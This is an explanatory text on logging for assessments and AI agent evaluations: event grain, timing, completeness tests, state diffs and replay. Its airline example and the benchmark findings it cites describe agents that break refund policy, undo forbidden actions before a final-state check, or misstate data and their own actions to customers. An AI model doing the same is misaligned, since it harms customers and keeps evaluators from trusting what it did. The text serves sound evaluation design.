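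ADAGE and the semantic template both rely on designers to choose the important moments in advance. *Open Game Data*, by Gagnon, Swanson and Harpstead, instead proposes "Capture then Analyze", in which games should record enough for researchers outside the original team to run analyses nobody has foreseen, and ideally enough to reconstruct the whole experience of play. Their system collects 2 to 10 million events a day from 21 games, so recording broadly is at least feasible for events of this size.

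Their format also has a place for inferences. Programs called detectors can read the log and insert calculated events, such as a sign that the player is idle or frustrated. Every event has a field that identifies its source, either the game or a particular detector, and another field can give the exact version of the code. An analyst can then remove the calculated events, or replace them when someone writes a better detector, without changing the record of what the player did. The airline's evaluators could add "complied with policy" to their log in this way, as long as they also keep the events the label is based on.

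### Four grains for recording an agent

Designers can log an agent's activity at roughly four levels of detail. The smallest unit is the token, a word or piece of a word, which is what a language model reads and writes. Next is the tool call, with its name, its arguments (the values the agent supplies, such as a booking number) and its result. A turn, as used here, is everything that happens between a customer's message and the agent's reply. A phase of work is a process state, such as "checking the facts" or "making the payment", and may cover many tool calls or several turns.

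| Grain | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The exact wording of the agent's output and, if the software saves the model's probabilities, how close it came to writing something else | Whether a payment the agent requested went through |
| Tool call | Which records the agent opened, what it tried to change, in what order, and what came back | Why it made the call, and what it told the customer |
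| Turn | What the customer asked for and what the agent answered | What the agent did and undid before answering |
| Phase of work | How the agent divided a long run between different kinds of work | Whether it opened the right booking, or whether the phase labels are correct |

Tokens, like raw events, depend on the platform. Different models divide the same sentence into different tokens, so an indicator such as "tokens written before the first tool call" isn't directly comparable between models. Even a complete record of a model's output omits what happens outside the model. It can show that the model requested a 240-dollar refund, but evaluators need the result of the call to know whether the payment system sent the money.

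Logging one event per tool call is convenient when each tool does one thing. But if an agent has a tool that runs any program the agent writes, a single call could open 50 bookings and refund 10 of them. Evaluators could then learn almost nothing from the tool's name, and would need the program's text and a separate record from the booking system.

Recording one event per turn works for claims about conversation, such as whether the agent gave in after a customer pressed for an exception. But in Run B the agent paid the refund and reversed it before replying, so neither the messages nor the account balances at the start and end of the turn would show the payment.

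Grouping steps into phases makes a run of several thousand steps readable, but where each phase starts and stops is a matter of interpretation. If an agent opens the refund policy after it has paid, one analyst may call this checking and another part of the payment. It is therefore better to record the tool calls and compute the phases from them afterward than to record phases instead of tool calls.

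### The airline runs at two levels of detail

Suppose one version of the airline's log contains only a label for each run, which a program assigns by checking the final database and reply. A second version lists the tool calls with their arguments.

| Run | Label only | Tool names and arguments, then the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | Complied with policy | get_booking(R17); get_policy(refunds); declines |
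| B | Complied with policy | issue_refund(R17, 240); reverse_refund(R17, 240); declines |
| C | Complied with policy | declines |

A stricter labeling program might flag the refund in Run B, but Runs A and C would still get the same label, because neither agent broke the refund policy. Only the tool calls show which agent checked the booking.

A log needs to record each tool call's arguments and result as well as its name. If the agent in a fourth run opened booking R71 by mistake, read the policy and declined, a log of tool names alone would make that run look just like Run A. Without results, the log would not show whether a call to get_booking(R17) returned an error and so gave the agent no facts to apply.

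### A rule for choosing

An analyst can always turn detailed records into coarser ones, but can't recover details that were never recorded. For example, someone with a list of tool calls can count the calls in each turn, but someone with only the count can't tell which calls they were. The designer should therefore find the finest distinction that any planned indicator relies on, and record events at that level of detail.

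The indicators in the airline's specification table require a record of each message and each tool call, with the call's arguments and result, in one shared sequence. They don't require a separate record for each token. If the evaluators later wanted to know how close the agent came to paying, they would need the model's token probabilities, which the text doesn't preserve. They might be able to recompute these if they had the complete input and their own copy of the model, but not if they had used the model through a company that no longer offered it.

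The rule works only for events with enough context. A log of every mouse position is detailed, but without the screen layout an analyst can't convert it into events such as "opened booking". When storage is limited, dropping some of the smallest events is often better than dropping the fields needed to interpret the rest.

Once the minimum is clear, the designer can estimate how much data finer detail would add. According to Kerr and Chung, about 135 people playing a simple puzzle game for half an hour can generate over 400,000 rows, or roughly 3,000 each. If a typical agent run has 40 tool calls and 20,000 tokens of output, a thousand runs would produce 40,000 records at one per tool call, or 20 million at one per token. Saving the full text of each message and call preserves the wording without a separate record for each token, and compression can reduce the space further.

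Detail also makes a log harder to analyze. The more complicated levels of Save Patch each had 100 to 200 distinct actions, but any one attempt contained only five to ten. The clustering method couldn't group the rarest actions, so Kerr and Chung left those that occurred in fewer than five attempts at a level out of the analysis. The actions stayed in the log for anyone with a larger sample or a different method. The airline's evaluators can likewise keep the detail and make their log easier to read by giving each tool call a general category, such as "read", "payment" or "message", next to its exact name and arguments. A reviewer can then skim the categories and open the details of any run in which a payment comes before a read.

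## Recording time and order

A log can record the order of events, the time of each event, and the duration of a process state, such as reading a page. All three may come from the same column of timestamps, but they support different inferences.

Analysts can often interpret events from their order alone. *Log and Process Data* describes a test taker who selects option A and then option C. As long as the log keeps the two events in order, an analyst can tell without timestamps that the final answer is C. Order can also be the only difference between two kinds of behavior. *Process Data*, a training module on assessment logs by Zhang, He and Kwon, compares previewing a question with reviewing it. A student who previews enters the question, leaves, returns, answers and leaves, while a student who reviews enters, answers, leaves, returns and leaves. Counting events can't distinguish these students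 because both logs contain two entries, two exits and one answer.

A timestamp can be an absolute date and time or the time since a starting point, such as the opening of the test. Relative times are enough for measuring durations. Absolute times also let an analyst match the log to outside events, such as a server failure.

The airline example also depends on the date inside the simulated world. Suppose the evaluators add a customer who booked ten hours ago, but the simulated airline takes its date from the computer it runs on. If they repeat the test 24 hours later, the booking will be 34 hours old and the correct answer will change from paying to refusing. The log therefore has to include the simulated date as well as the real one.

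A duration needs two events, so if the software loses either one, the analyst can't compute it, even if every other timestamp is accurate.

| Inference about Run B | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| The agent paid the refund and then reversed it | The order of the two events |
| The refund stood for 40 seconds | The time of each event, from the same clock |
| The refund was outstanding when the payment server failed | Absolute times that match the server's own log |
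| The agent needed only a few seconds of work to reverse it | The start and end of each piece of work, and the waiting in between |

### Response times and disengaged test takers

For nearly three decades, researchers have used response times to find test takers who aren't trying. Someone who answers a question before they could have read it is probably guessing, and counting the guess as a real attempt can make the person look less able than they are. Researchers usually set a time threshold and treat any faster response as disengaged.

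The simplest approach is to use the same threshold for every question. The three-second rule, for example, counts any response under three seconds as disengaged. But some questions take longer to read than others. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* set each question's threshold at 10 percent of the average time people spent on it. The median threshold was 2.99 seconds, but the range was 1.78 to 5.15 seconds. On the question with the longest threshold, a four-second guess would count as a serious answer under the three-second rule.

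Goldhammer et al. (2021) describe two other ways to set a threshold for each question. In visual inspection, a person looks at a graph of response times, which often has one hump for rapid guesses and another for serious answers, and sets the threshold between them. The other method finds the response time at which the proportion of correct answers rises above what guessing would produce. In PIAAC, the survey of adult skills, the proportion expected from guessing was usually zero, so the method is called "P+>0%".

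Any threshold divides responses into two groups, so researchers need evidence that the groups differ in engagement. *Test-taking engagement in PIAAC* (Goldhammer et al., 2016) used data from PIAAC's first round to compare both methods with fixed thresholds of three and five seconds. Goldhammer and colleagues expected disengaged responses to be correct only as often as chance allows, and engaged responses to be correct much more often. The table gives the percentage correct for engaged responses, then for disengaged ones.

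| Domain | Five seconds | Three seconds | Visual inspection | P+>0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 55 / 2 | 55 / 1 | 56 / 2 | 56 / 0 |
| Numeracy | 64 / 9 | 63 / 4 | 63 / 7 | 63 / 0 |
| Problem solving | 40 / 0 | 40 / 0 | 43 / 1 | 43 / 0 |

All four methods separate the groups well. The P+>0% method puts its threshold where correct answers begin, so the zeros in the last column are not independent evidence for it. The accuracy of its engaged responses does support it. They were correct about as often as under the other methods, and counting many more guesses as engaged should have lowered that rate.

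The researchers also checked whether more proficient people did better within each group. Proficiency should help when people are engaged but make no difference when everyone is guessing. On a literacy question that Goldhammer et al. reproduce, this held for every method except the five-second threshold. With that threshold, more proficient people also did better among the responses classified as disengaged, so a fair number of those responses must have been serious.

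The OECD's *Measuring disengagement in the Survey of Adult Skills* extends this approach by setting each question's threshold at the shortest time, of at least five seconds, at which the estimated chance of success exceeded 10 percent. Nearly all the thresholds fell between five seconds and three minutes, so a fixed five-second rule would miss many people who gave up early on questions with longer thresholds. The survey, known as PIAAC, also assigned questions at random to the first or second half of the test. Disengagement on the same question was 1 to 10 percentage points higher in the second half, and because the assignment was random, differences between the people can't explain the increase.

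That result fits the idea that people get tired and stop trying, but they may also have become quicker at recognizing questions they couldn't answer. The OECD calls this "rational skipping", and researchers can't distinguish it from a lack of effort using a response time.

Thresholds also misclassify some responses, because the slowest guesses take longer than the fastest serious answers. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, cite an earlier experiment in which various threshold methods misclassified 8.0 to 16.4 percent of responses. They simulated 4,680 combinations of conditions, so they knew which responses were guesses. A method that fits two overlapping distributions to the response times was the most robust. Another method, which sets the threshold at the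 time when accuracy rises above chance, was accurate when it worked, but it often set a threshold even when the simulation contained no guessers.

Accuracy is also an imperfect check on whether a response was a rapid guess. In *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing in Plausible Values Estimation*, 32 to 34 percent of the responses flagged as rapid guesses were correct, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Some of these people may have known the answer. But Holopainen and colleagues also describe a study in which rapid guessers preferred the middle options and were right 33 percent of the time when the answer was B. This uncertainty is another reason to log the response time itself rather than a label such as "disengaged".

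Other events in the log can sometimes show what a short time means. Persic-Beck, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022), in *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked*, studied a test that prevented people from responding for the first two seconds. The researchers used what people did after the block to distinguish rapid guesses and omissions from accidental clicks.

### What a long pause can mean

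Long times are harder to interpret than short ones. Nobody can read a page of text in one second, but someone who spends three minutes on it might be reading carefully, struggling, or distracted. Ercikan, Guo and Por describe research on complex problem-solving in which students who spent very little or very much time on a task both did poorly on average. *Identifying Disengaged Responding in Multiple-Choice Items* includes slow responses as a possible form of disengagement, and a threshold for fast responses can't detect them.

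Some researchers treat time without interaction as a sign of planning. In a sample log printed by Zhang and colleagues, a student makes the first change to a simulated climate-control system after 25.1 seconds and finishes the task after 62.2. The student may have spent those 25.1 seconds planning, but the log would look the same if the student had been reading the instructions.

Before interpreting a gap in a log, an analyst has to know whether the test taker actually paused. Suppose a log shows a student clicking into a text box at 10 seconds and leaving it at 100 seconds, with nothing in between. If the software logs every keystroke, the student typed nothing for 90 seconds. But some software logs text only when the test taker leaves the box, in which case the student may have been typing the whole time. According to *Log and Process Data*, interpreting idle time depends on knowing which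 interactions and system changes the log would have captured.

Screen layout also affects how accurately time can be assigned to questions. If a screen shows one question, the time before the first answer belongs to that question, but if it shows five, the analyst has to make assumptions about which one the person was reading.

### Four clocks for an agent

A three-second rule would make little sense for an agent, because models process text much faster than people do. It also isn't needed for Run C. The agent declined without opening the booking, and the missing tool call is better evidence than the speed of the reply.

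An agent's clock time includes the model's computation, the execution of tools and network delay. It also depends on the model provider's rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer may send in a given period. *Model Concurrency*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its harness Inspect, describes these limits as the main constraint on how many model calls an evaluator can run at once. When a provider rejects a request, the harness waits and tries again, typically waiting longer after each failure. The institute has warned that evaluators who hit the limits too often can wait minutes for a retry. The same agent can therefore look slower just because the evaluators started 50 runs together.

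Inspect also measures working time, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* defines as clock time minus the time a run spends waiting. Waiting includes failed model requests and the delays before their retries, queues for shared resources, and time spent waiting for a person to approve or answer something. If two waits overlap, Inspect subtracts the overlap only once. If one part of the run is waiting while another is making a model request or tool call, that time usually counts as working time.

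In Run B, the refund went through at 12.0 seconds and the agent reversed it at 52.0. Suppose the 40 seconds between them went like this:

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12.0 to 47.0 | The provider rejected the next model request, and the harness waited and retried |
| 47.0 to 51.0 | The model wrote a tool call to reverse the refund |
| 51.0 to 52.0 | The payment system reversed it |

The working time is 40 − 35 = 5 seconds. The agent asked for the reversal in the next thing it wrote, but an analyst with only the two timestamps might conclude that it took 40 seconds to notice its mistake. The airline was without the money for the full 40 seconds, so clock time is the right measure of its exposure, but not of how quickly the agent corrects itself.

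Inspect's log records each model call's start time, completion time, working time and number of retries, as listed in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event*. Here the call started at 12.0, finished at 51.0 and had a working time of 4 seconds, so it spent 51.0 − 12.0 − 4.0 = 35 seconds waiting.

Working time can be too high because, for some providers, Inspect can't separate a successful request from the retries before it and counts both. It can also be too low, because a program that the agent left running in the background may keep going while the run counts as waiting. The definition has also changed. An earlier version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Errors and Limits* excluded only failed model requests and waits for shared resources. Comparing working times from different months therefore requires knowing which version of the harness produced each one.

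Evaluators can count tokens instead of using a clock, but they have to decide which tokens to count. A scaffold normally sends the whole conversation back to the model with each call. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens in each of ten calls and nothing else enters the conversation. It has written 10,000 tokens and read 0 + 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 9,000 = 45,000, for a total of 55,000. After 20 calls it has written 20,000 and read 190,000, so doubling the calls has nearly quadrupled the total. Inspect can count all tokens, only those the model writes, or a weighted mix, such as all output plus a tenth of the input. After ten calls, that mix would come to 14,500.

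The other alternative is to count turns. In Inspect, a turn is one output from the model. Since "turn" can also mean a customer's message and the agent's reply together, "model turn" is a clearer name. Retries don't add model turns. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) uses model turns as the horizontal axis of a tool for reading long agent runs. The tool numbers the model's outputs in order and lines up the other events with them. The axis shows order, not elapsed time, so two neighboring points may be a second or an hour apart. On this axis, Run B's refund and its reversal are one step apart.

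| Measure | What it counts | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Everything between two moments | Rate limits, retries and slow networks |
| Working time | Clock time minus the waiting that the harness detects | Hidden retries, background programs and changes of definition |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads or writes | Repeated input, and differences in how models divide text |
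| Model turns | Outputs from the model | One output may be a single word and the next a long program |

The choice between clock time and working time can affect scores as well as descriptions. Evaluators often stop a run when it reaches a limit on time, tokens or turns. The harness then scores whatever the agent has produced, and this unfinished work is nearly always wrong. Under a clock-time limit, an agent can fail a task it would have passed if the model provider had been less busy. The UK AI Security Institute suggests combining limits, for example 10 minutes of working time with 30 minutes of clock time as a backstop. The Inspect framework records which kind of limit ended a run, so an analyst can distinguish agents that ran out of time from agents that gave a wrong answer.

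### When several agents work at once

So far, every run has been a single sequence. But some agents delegate work to sub-agents, and when these run at the same time, the order of events is less clear. For example, the airline's main agent might start two sub-agents, one to look up the policy and one to handle the payment.

| Span | Parent | Tool call | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy sub-agent | Main agent | get_policy(refunds) | 10.0 | 14.0 |
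| Payment sub-agent | Main agent | issue_refund(R17, 240) | 11.0 | 12.0 |

The evidence rule requires the agent to open the policy before it changes any balance. This run passes that part of the rule if the log is sorted by start time, which puts the policy first, but fails if the log is sorted by end time, which puts the refund first. End times are the better guide here because the text of the policy arrived two seconds after the refund went through. But even if the policy had arrived at 10.5 seconds, it would have reached only the sub-agent that requested it, and these two rows don't show that the payment sub-agent ever received it.

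A single list of events can't represent this, so the log needs to record spans, which are stretches of work with an identifier, a beginning and an end. Each span also carries the identifier of its parent, the span it started inside. The Inspect evaluation framework logs both identifiers and can use them to turn a flat list of events into a tree. An analyst can then see that the policy lookup and the refund belong to different branches, and check the messages between the branches to find out what information each sub-agent had.

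Numbering model turns isn't enough to order events when several agents are running. Pilditch and colleagues give each sub-agent its own lane on the Transect axis, but they caution that positions on it don't establish the exact order across agents or whether two agents were working at the same time. When Transect reconstructs a run, it may place all of a sub-agent's activity after the event that started the sub-agent, even if the main agent was still working. Timestamps can help if the computers' clocks agree, which designers have to test.

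### Timing fields to record

For each event:

- its position in the run, from a single counter if one program receives all the events
- the start time and, for anything that lasts, the end time, as absolute times with a time zone
- the working time and the number of retries, for model and tool calls
- the number of the model turn and the tokens read and written, for model calls
- the identifiers of the agent, the span and the parent span

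For each run:

- the date and time inside the simulated world at the start, and whether that clock moves
- the limits in force, and which of them, if any, ended the run
- the version of the harness, since it determines what counts as working time

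## Recording changes of state and testing completeness

Accurate timestamps let an analyst tell when the agent called the refund tool. To find out what the call changed, the analyst also needs a record of what the airline's database contained before and after the call.

Researchers use "state" in two senses. A process state is a stretch of someone's work, such as reading a page, while an environment state is the contents of the simulated world at one moment. Thirty seconds into Run B, the process state might be "making the payment", and the environment state includes a 240-dollar refund. Either can change without the other. An agent can move from checking facts to writing a reply while the database stays the same, and the airline's software might cancel a flight while the agent is reading the policy.

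In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) further divide the environment state into database state, which persists, and session state, which covers temporary facts such as whether the customer has logged in. If an agent opens a booking before the customer has proved their identity, the database doesn't change, so an analyst needs the session state to see the fault.

### Turning events into process states

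A finite-state machine is a set of rules for working out process states from events. It has a fixed list of states, a starting state, and a list of transitions. The transition δ(q, x) = q′ means that event x moves the test taker from state q to state q′. The R package LogFSM applies such machines to the logs of finished assessments.

Suppose a reading task has a question page, a document, and a separate page about the document's source. Clicking "open" goes one page deeper, and "back" returns to the previous page.

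| Time (seconds) | Event | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Task starts | None | Question |
| 8 | Open | Question | Document |
| 20 | Open | Document | Source |
| 26 | Back | Source | Document |
| 41 | Back | Document | Question |
| 50 | Next | Question | End |

The two "back" clicks are identical as raw events, but the machine distinguishes them by tracking the current state: δ(Source, back) = Document and δ(Document, back) = Question. The visits total 8 + 9 = 17 seconds on the question, 12 + 15 = 27 on the document and 6 on the source.

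A designer can choose the states before anyone writes the software, because the states come from a theory of how people do the task. The state machine also helps to find errors. If the log contains a "back" click on the question page, where the machine has no transition for it, either the software malfunctioned or the designer forgot a case.

For the airline agent, the states might be "checking", "paying" and "replying", with tool calls as the triggers. To build the state machine, analysts have to decide whether opening the policy after a payment counts as checking. They record the decision as either δ(paying, get_policy) = checking or δ(paying, get_policy) = paying. The choice may be wrong, but it applies equally to every run, and a critic can change it and recompute the results.

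### Four tests of completeness

A machine can follow only the transitions that the software logged. *Log and Process Data* describes four completeness conditions, which test what an analyst can reconstruct from a log alone. Kroehne (2022) restates them in *CBA ItemBuilder Workshop* for people who write computer-based test items.

A log is response-complete if an analyst can rebuild the final answer from it. In the Job Search task, where people bookmark suitable job sites, the answer is the final set of bookmarks. Suppose someone bookmarks three sites and then removes one. If the software logs additions but not removals, the rebuilt answer will have three bookmarks instead of two. This test works without timestamps as long as the events are in order. If the software also stores final answers separately, comparing them with the rebuilt ones is an easy way to find missing events.

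Progress-completeness requires the same thing at every moment. Software that logs text only when the test taker leaves the text box doesn't meet this requirement, because an analyst can rebuild the finished text but not what had been typed at an earlier moment. Kroehne points out that with a progress-complete log, researchers can work out what the results would have been if the test had stopped at any chosen point. For example, they could find out how many people would have finished under a shorter time limit.

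A log is state-complete if it contains enough events to identify every transition between the process states that researchers want to distinguish. The PISA 2015 student questionnaire had a button that opened a list of the questions. The software logged when a student opened the list but not when they closed it, so researchers couldn't separate the time spent on the list from the time spent answering. The same log could be state-complete for a study that didn't need that distinction.

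A log is replay-complete if someone could use it to make a video of what was on the screen throughout the session. This requires a record of everything visible and every event that changed it. Kroehne demonstrates an experimental replay feature in the CBA ItemBuilder, a program for creating test items, and suggests using replays to check that a log is complete. *Log and Process Data* notes that the preview doesn't display the mouse pointer. This wouldn't matter to a researcher studying which answers people chose, but it would to one studying how they hovered between two options.

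A log that passes the replay test normally passes the first two as well, because answers appear on the screen as people enter them. It might still fail the state-completeness test, since even a perfect video can't show whether someone is reading or daydreaming.

### The same tests for an agent

Kroehne's conditions apply to people working at a screen. The agent versions in this table are analogies, not definitions from the literature.

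| Condition | Question to ask of an agent's log | Example of a log that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Response-complete | Can an analyst rebuild the final reply and everything the agent submitted? | It contains the agent's messages but not the files it handed in |
| Progress-complete | Can an analyst rebuild the work and the environment as they stood after any step? | It contains only the final database |
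| State-complete | Can an analyst identify every transition between the chosen phases of work? | It contains payments but not reads, so "checking" has no beginning |
| Replay-complete | Can an analyst show everything the model received and produced, in order? | It contains the full conversation but not the shortened version that the model received after context compaction |

A progress-complete log would let evaluators estimate how an agent would have scored under a tighter limit without rerunning it. The harness Inspect can help because its log can hold intermediate scores as well as a final one, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The estimate is reliable only if the agent would have worked the same way under the tighter limit, which is doubtful when its instructions mention the limit.

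Run C, in which the agent declined without opening the booking, shows why evaluators need to test for state-completeness before interpreting a missing event. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) notes that an empty list of tool calls can mean the agent chose to call nothing, it had no tools, or the software failed to record the calls. Evaluators can rule out the last possibility by making a call themselves and checking that it appears in the list.

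Cao and colleagues do define a completeness condition specifically for agents. A trace is "procedure-complete" if it contains the environment state, the agent's observations, the agent's actions and the user's actions at every step. The purpose is to let an auditor make four comparisons:

- what the tools returned, against what the agent told the customer about it
- the policy, against what the agent told the customer the policy was
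- the policy, against the changes the agent made
- what the agent claimed to have done, against what it did

If the agent in Run C told the customer "I've checked your booking", the last comparison would show that the statement was false. This condition is stricter than response-completeness because it requires the intermediate states. It also covers whether the agent is honest with the customer, which the log of a person's test rarely needs to record.

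### Snapshots and diffs

A snapshot is a copy of the environment, or a chosen part of it, at one moment. A state diff shows what changed between two moments. In a database, it lists the records added, deleted or modified. The four main ways of recording the environment give different results for Run B, in which the agent paid the refund at 12.0 seconds and reversed it at 52.0.

| Method | What it gives for Run B | What it can miss |
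|---|---|---|
| Snapshots at the start and end | No refund at either time | Anything the agent undid before the end |
| A snapshot every 60 seconds | No refund at 0 or 60 seconds | Changes that came and went between snapshots |
| A diff after every tool call | 240 dollars paid, then 240 dollars returned | Changes undone within a single call |
| Replay from the logged actions | Both changes, if the simulated airline responds as it did before | Anything that the logged actions don't determine |

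The first method gives only the net change, 240 − 240 = 0. The diffs give both terms of that sum.

Taking snapshots more often helps, but how much it helps depends on the speed of the run. If the snapshot times were unrelated to what the agent was doing, snapshots every 60 seconds would have had a two-in-three chance of catching the refund, which stood for 40 seconds. But the agent spent 35 of those seconds waiting for the model provider. On a less busy day, the refund would have stood for only 5 seconds, and the chance of catching the same mistake would have been one in twelve.

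Diffs also take up less space than full copies. The airline database in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Saving a full copy after each of 40 tool calls would store 2,800 × 40 = 112,000 records, nearly all of them unchanged. With an initial snapshot and all the diffs, an analyst can rebuild the database as it stood after any call.

One missing diff makes every later reconstruction wrong, so a final snapshot is worth saving too. Applying all the diffs to the initial snapshot should reproduce the final one. If it doesn't, the software lost a diff or something changed the database outside the recorded calls.

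A diff shows what changed but not necessarily who changed it. In the earlier example with two sub-agents, one looked up the policy from 10.0 to 14.0 seconds while the other issued a refund that finished at 12.0. If the software compares the database before and after the policy lookup, the diff will include the refund, even though the lookup only read a document. A diff can also include a booking change that one of the airline's background programs made during the call. It is safer to have the database log each change as it happens, with the identifier of the call or program that made it. The log will also record a refund that is reversed within the same call, which a diff would miss. This can happen when the agent writes and runs its own program.

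No diff contains reads, so diffs alone can't separate Run A from Run C.

The designer also has to decide what counts as part of the environment. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on recovering from crashes during agent training, divides the state of a sandbox (an isolated computer where an agent can work) into its files and its runtime state, such as running programs. A snapshot of the files alone would not include a server the agent had started. *Belayer* requires saving both parts and matching them with the model's logged context before resuming from that point.

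### Benchmarks that grade the final state

Many agent benchmarks check the environment's state only at the end of a run. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1: whether the final database is identical to the expected one, and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and its messages include 54.04 and 41.64.

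The simulated customer is a language model, so the conversation differs each time, and an agent can look things up in many different orders. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) gives this variation as the reason why τ-Bench, its successor τ²-bench and another benchmark, AppWorld, check the final state instead of comparing the agent's steps with a reference solution. The check is also fast and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Yao and colleagues made it possible by writing each task so that only one outcome is correct.

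*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses a stricter version for 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It computes the diff between snapshots taken before and after each run. Every change must either match one that the task calls for or involve only fields that the grader ignores, such as the time a record was last updated. An agent that makes any other change fails the task, so one that deletes the wrong calendar entry while creating the right one gets no credit.

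τ-Bench, as Yao and colleagues describe it, requires the final database to be identical to the expected one, so any stray change left in it would fail the check. Pysklo and colleagues' criticism that τ-Bench checks only the target state, and not whether the agent changed anything else, therefore seems unfair, at least to that design. Both τ-Bench and Agent-Diff can miss a forbidden change that the agent completely reversed, as in Run B. A new update time might be the only remaining sign, and Agent-Diff can ignore that field.

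Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward may not be sufficient for success. In their example, an agent issues a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the policy requires, and the database still ends up correct.

Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-Bench's retail and airline tasks and had GPT-5 review the transcripts. Between 27 and 78 percent of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes involved a violation, such as breaking the policy, misreporting data or ignoring what the customer wanted. The models completed between 18 and 58 percent of tasks in all four attempts under the benchmark's original scoring, and between 2 and 24 percent when only runs without violations counted as successes.

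These figures are probably more useful as a warning than as a measurement. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, and Cao and colleagues also found contradictory reward signals and other flaws in the benchmark itself. Many of the violations were false statements to the customer. Mistral-Large-3 mostly failed by misstating data or policy, which no record of the database would reveal. To catch such failures, evaluators need the messages and tool results as well as the diffs.

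Reducing the final state to a pass or a fail also hides differences among failures. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project's version history. Both get the same score, but a diff of the final state would easily distinguish them.

Benchmark designers can fix part of the problem by changing the environment. If the simulated airline kept a payment history, Run B would end with two extra entries, and a check of the final state alone would find them. A strict comparison would then also fail an agent that booked the wrong seat and corrected it a second later. The designer has to decide whether such a mistake should fail the run or only be logged for review.

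### What a replay can restore

Evaluators can avoid saving the environment repeatedly by saving its starting state and the agent's actions, then replaying those actions. This works well in τ-Bench, where the same call on the same database always has the same effect. Replaying Run B's tool calls from the original database should recreate both the refund and its reversal.

Such a replay has to use the model's recorded output because the model might not produce it again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output of models hosted by a provider varies even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. Computers round as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The details of the calculation depend on how many requests the provider processes together, which the evaluator doesn't control.

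Software can replay tool results in the same way, by returning the recorded result without running the tool. This recreates what the agent saw but doesn't change the environment. For example, replaying a message that the refund succeeded doesn't refund the 240 dollars. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns an agent to an earlier point in its work. The system replays the recorded model responses and tool results up to that point. Since this doesn't restore the files, it retrieves them from a version saved at that point. It restores only the files it was tracking, so evaluators have to know which ones those were, because a replay may look complete even though an untracked file is different.

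Truncated records cause a similar problem. Inspect's log records commands and file operations in the sandbox as events, but each of these events keeps only the first 100 lines of input and output. An analyst couldn't rebuild a 500-line file from one of them alone, although the arguments of the original tool call may contain the full text.

Outside services are harder to restore. If the agent looked up today's fares on a live website, the same request next week may return different fares. Recorded results solve this as long as the agent's actions stay the same. Replaying actions that change a live service is worse, since it could issue a real refund twice. *Belayer* excludes from its guarantee any remote service that the agent can write to, and evaluators should probably do the same unless the service has a test copy they can reset.

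When background programs or parallel agents are running, the outcome may depend on what happened first. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which studies how to debug groups of agents, notes that records of individual model and tool calls don't capture how those calls depended on each other. Its replay bundle therefore also includes the order of events, the dependencies between them, the initial state and the configuration. If a background program changed a booking between two of the agent's calls, the log must include that change as an event, or the replay will leave it out.

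Evaluators can measure how well a replay works by comparing its results with the original ones. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, had to do this because they built benchmark tasks from records of people using coding agents, and those records contained tool results but no snapshots of the users' files. They reconstructed the files, partly by inference, and then ran the original tool calls again. A language model scored the match between each new result and the recorded one from 0 to 1, and the average over all scored calls was the replay score:

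replay score = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

Shi and colleagues call the goal "trajectory equivalence", which is close to replay-completeness for agents. Their mean score was 0.9175, which is impressive given how much was missing. But an average can hide an important failure. If 39 of 40 calls match perfectly and the only mismatch is the refund, the score is still 0.975. The test also covers only what the original agent looked at. If that agent never opened a file, a badly reconstructed copy won't lower the score, but it could mislead the next agent that opens it.

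Sometimes evaluators want to replay a run up to a certain point and then let the model continue, for example to see whether it would still pay the refund if the policy were worded more clearly. The agent may then make calls that have no recorded result, such as opening booking R71 instead of R17. Khatchadourian advises evaluators either to supply a frozen copy of the whole environment or to decide in advance what happens when a call matches no recorded call, and to reset the environment between attempts.

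Running the whole task again with the same settings produces a new run, not a replay of the old one. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a model on the evaluator's own computer repeats exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed (the number that starts its random choices). But when Khatchadourian ran GPT-OSS 20B locally with a fixed seed and temperature zero, it reached the same decision in all eight attempts on only 86 percent of the cases in a compliance task. Khatchadourian doesn't say whether the model handled one request at a time. If it didn't, that might explain the difference.

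The number of attempts also affects such figures. If an agent makes one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the probability that all k attempts agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ. That is 73 percent for three attempts but about 43 percent for eight, so evaluators should compare agents over the same number of attempts.

An agent that makes the same decision every time may also take different steps to reach it. In a task about handling faulty financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts on 84 percent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26 percent. In one case, involving a trade with a negative price, the agent decided to quarantine the record every time, but in one attempt it also called a tool that passes the problem to a human. The logs did not consistently keep the arguments and results of tool calls, so Khatchadourian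 could not tell whether that request went through.

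## What to record from a run of an AI agent

Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of an agent's run into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, the execution is its loop of model calls and tool calls, and the outputs are what it submits and how the grader judges it.

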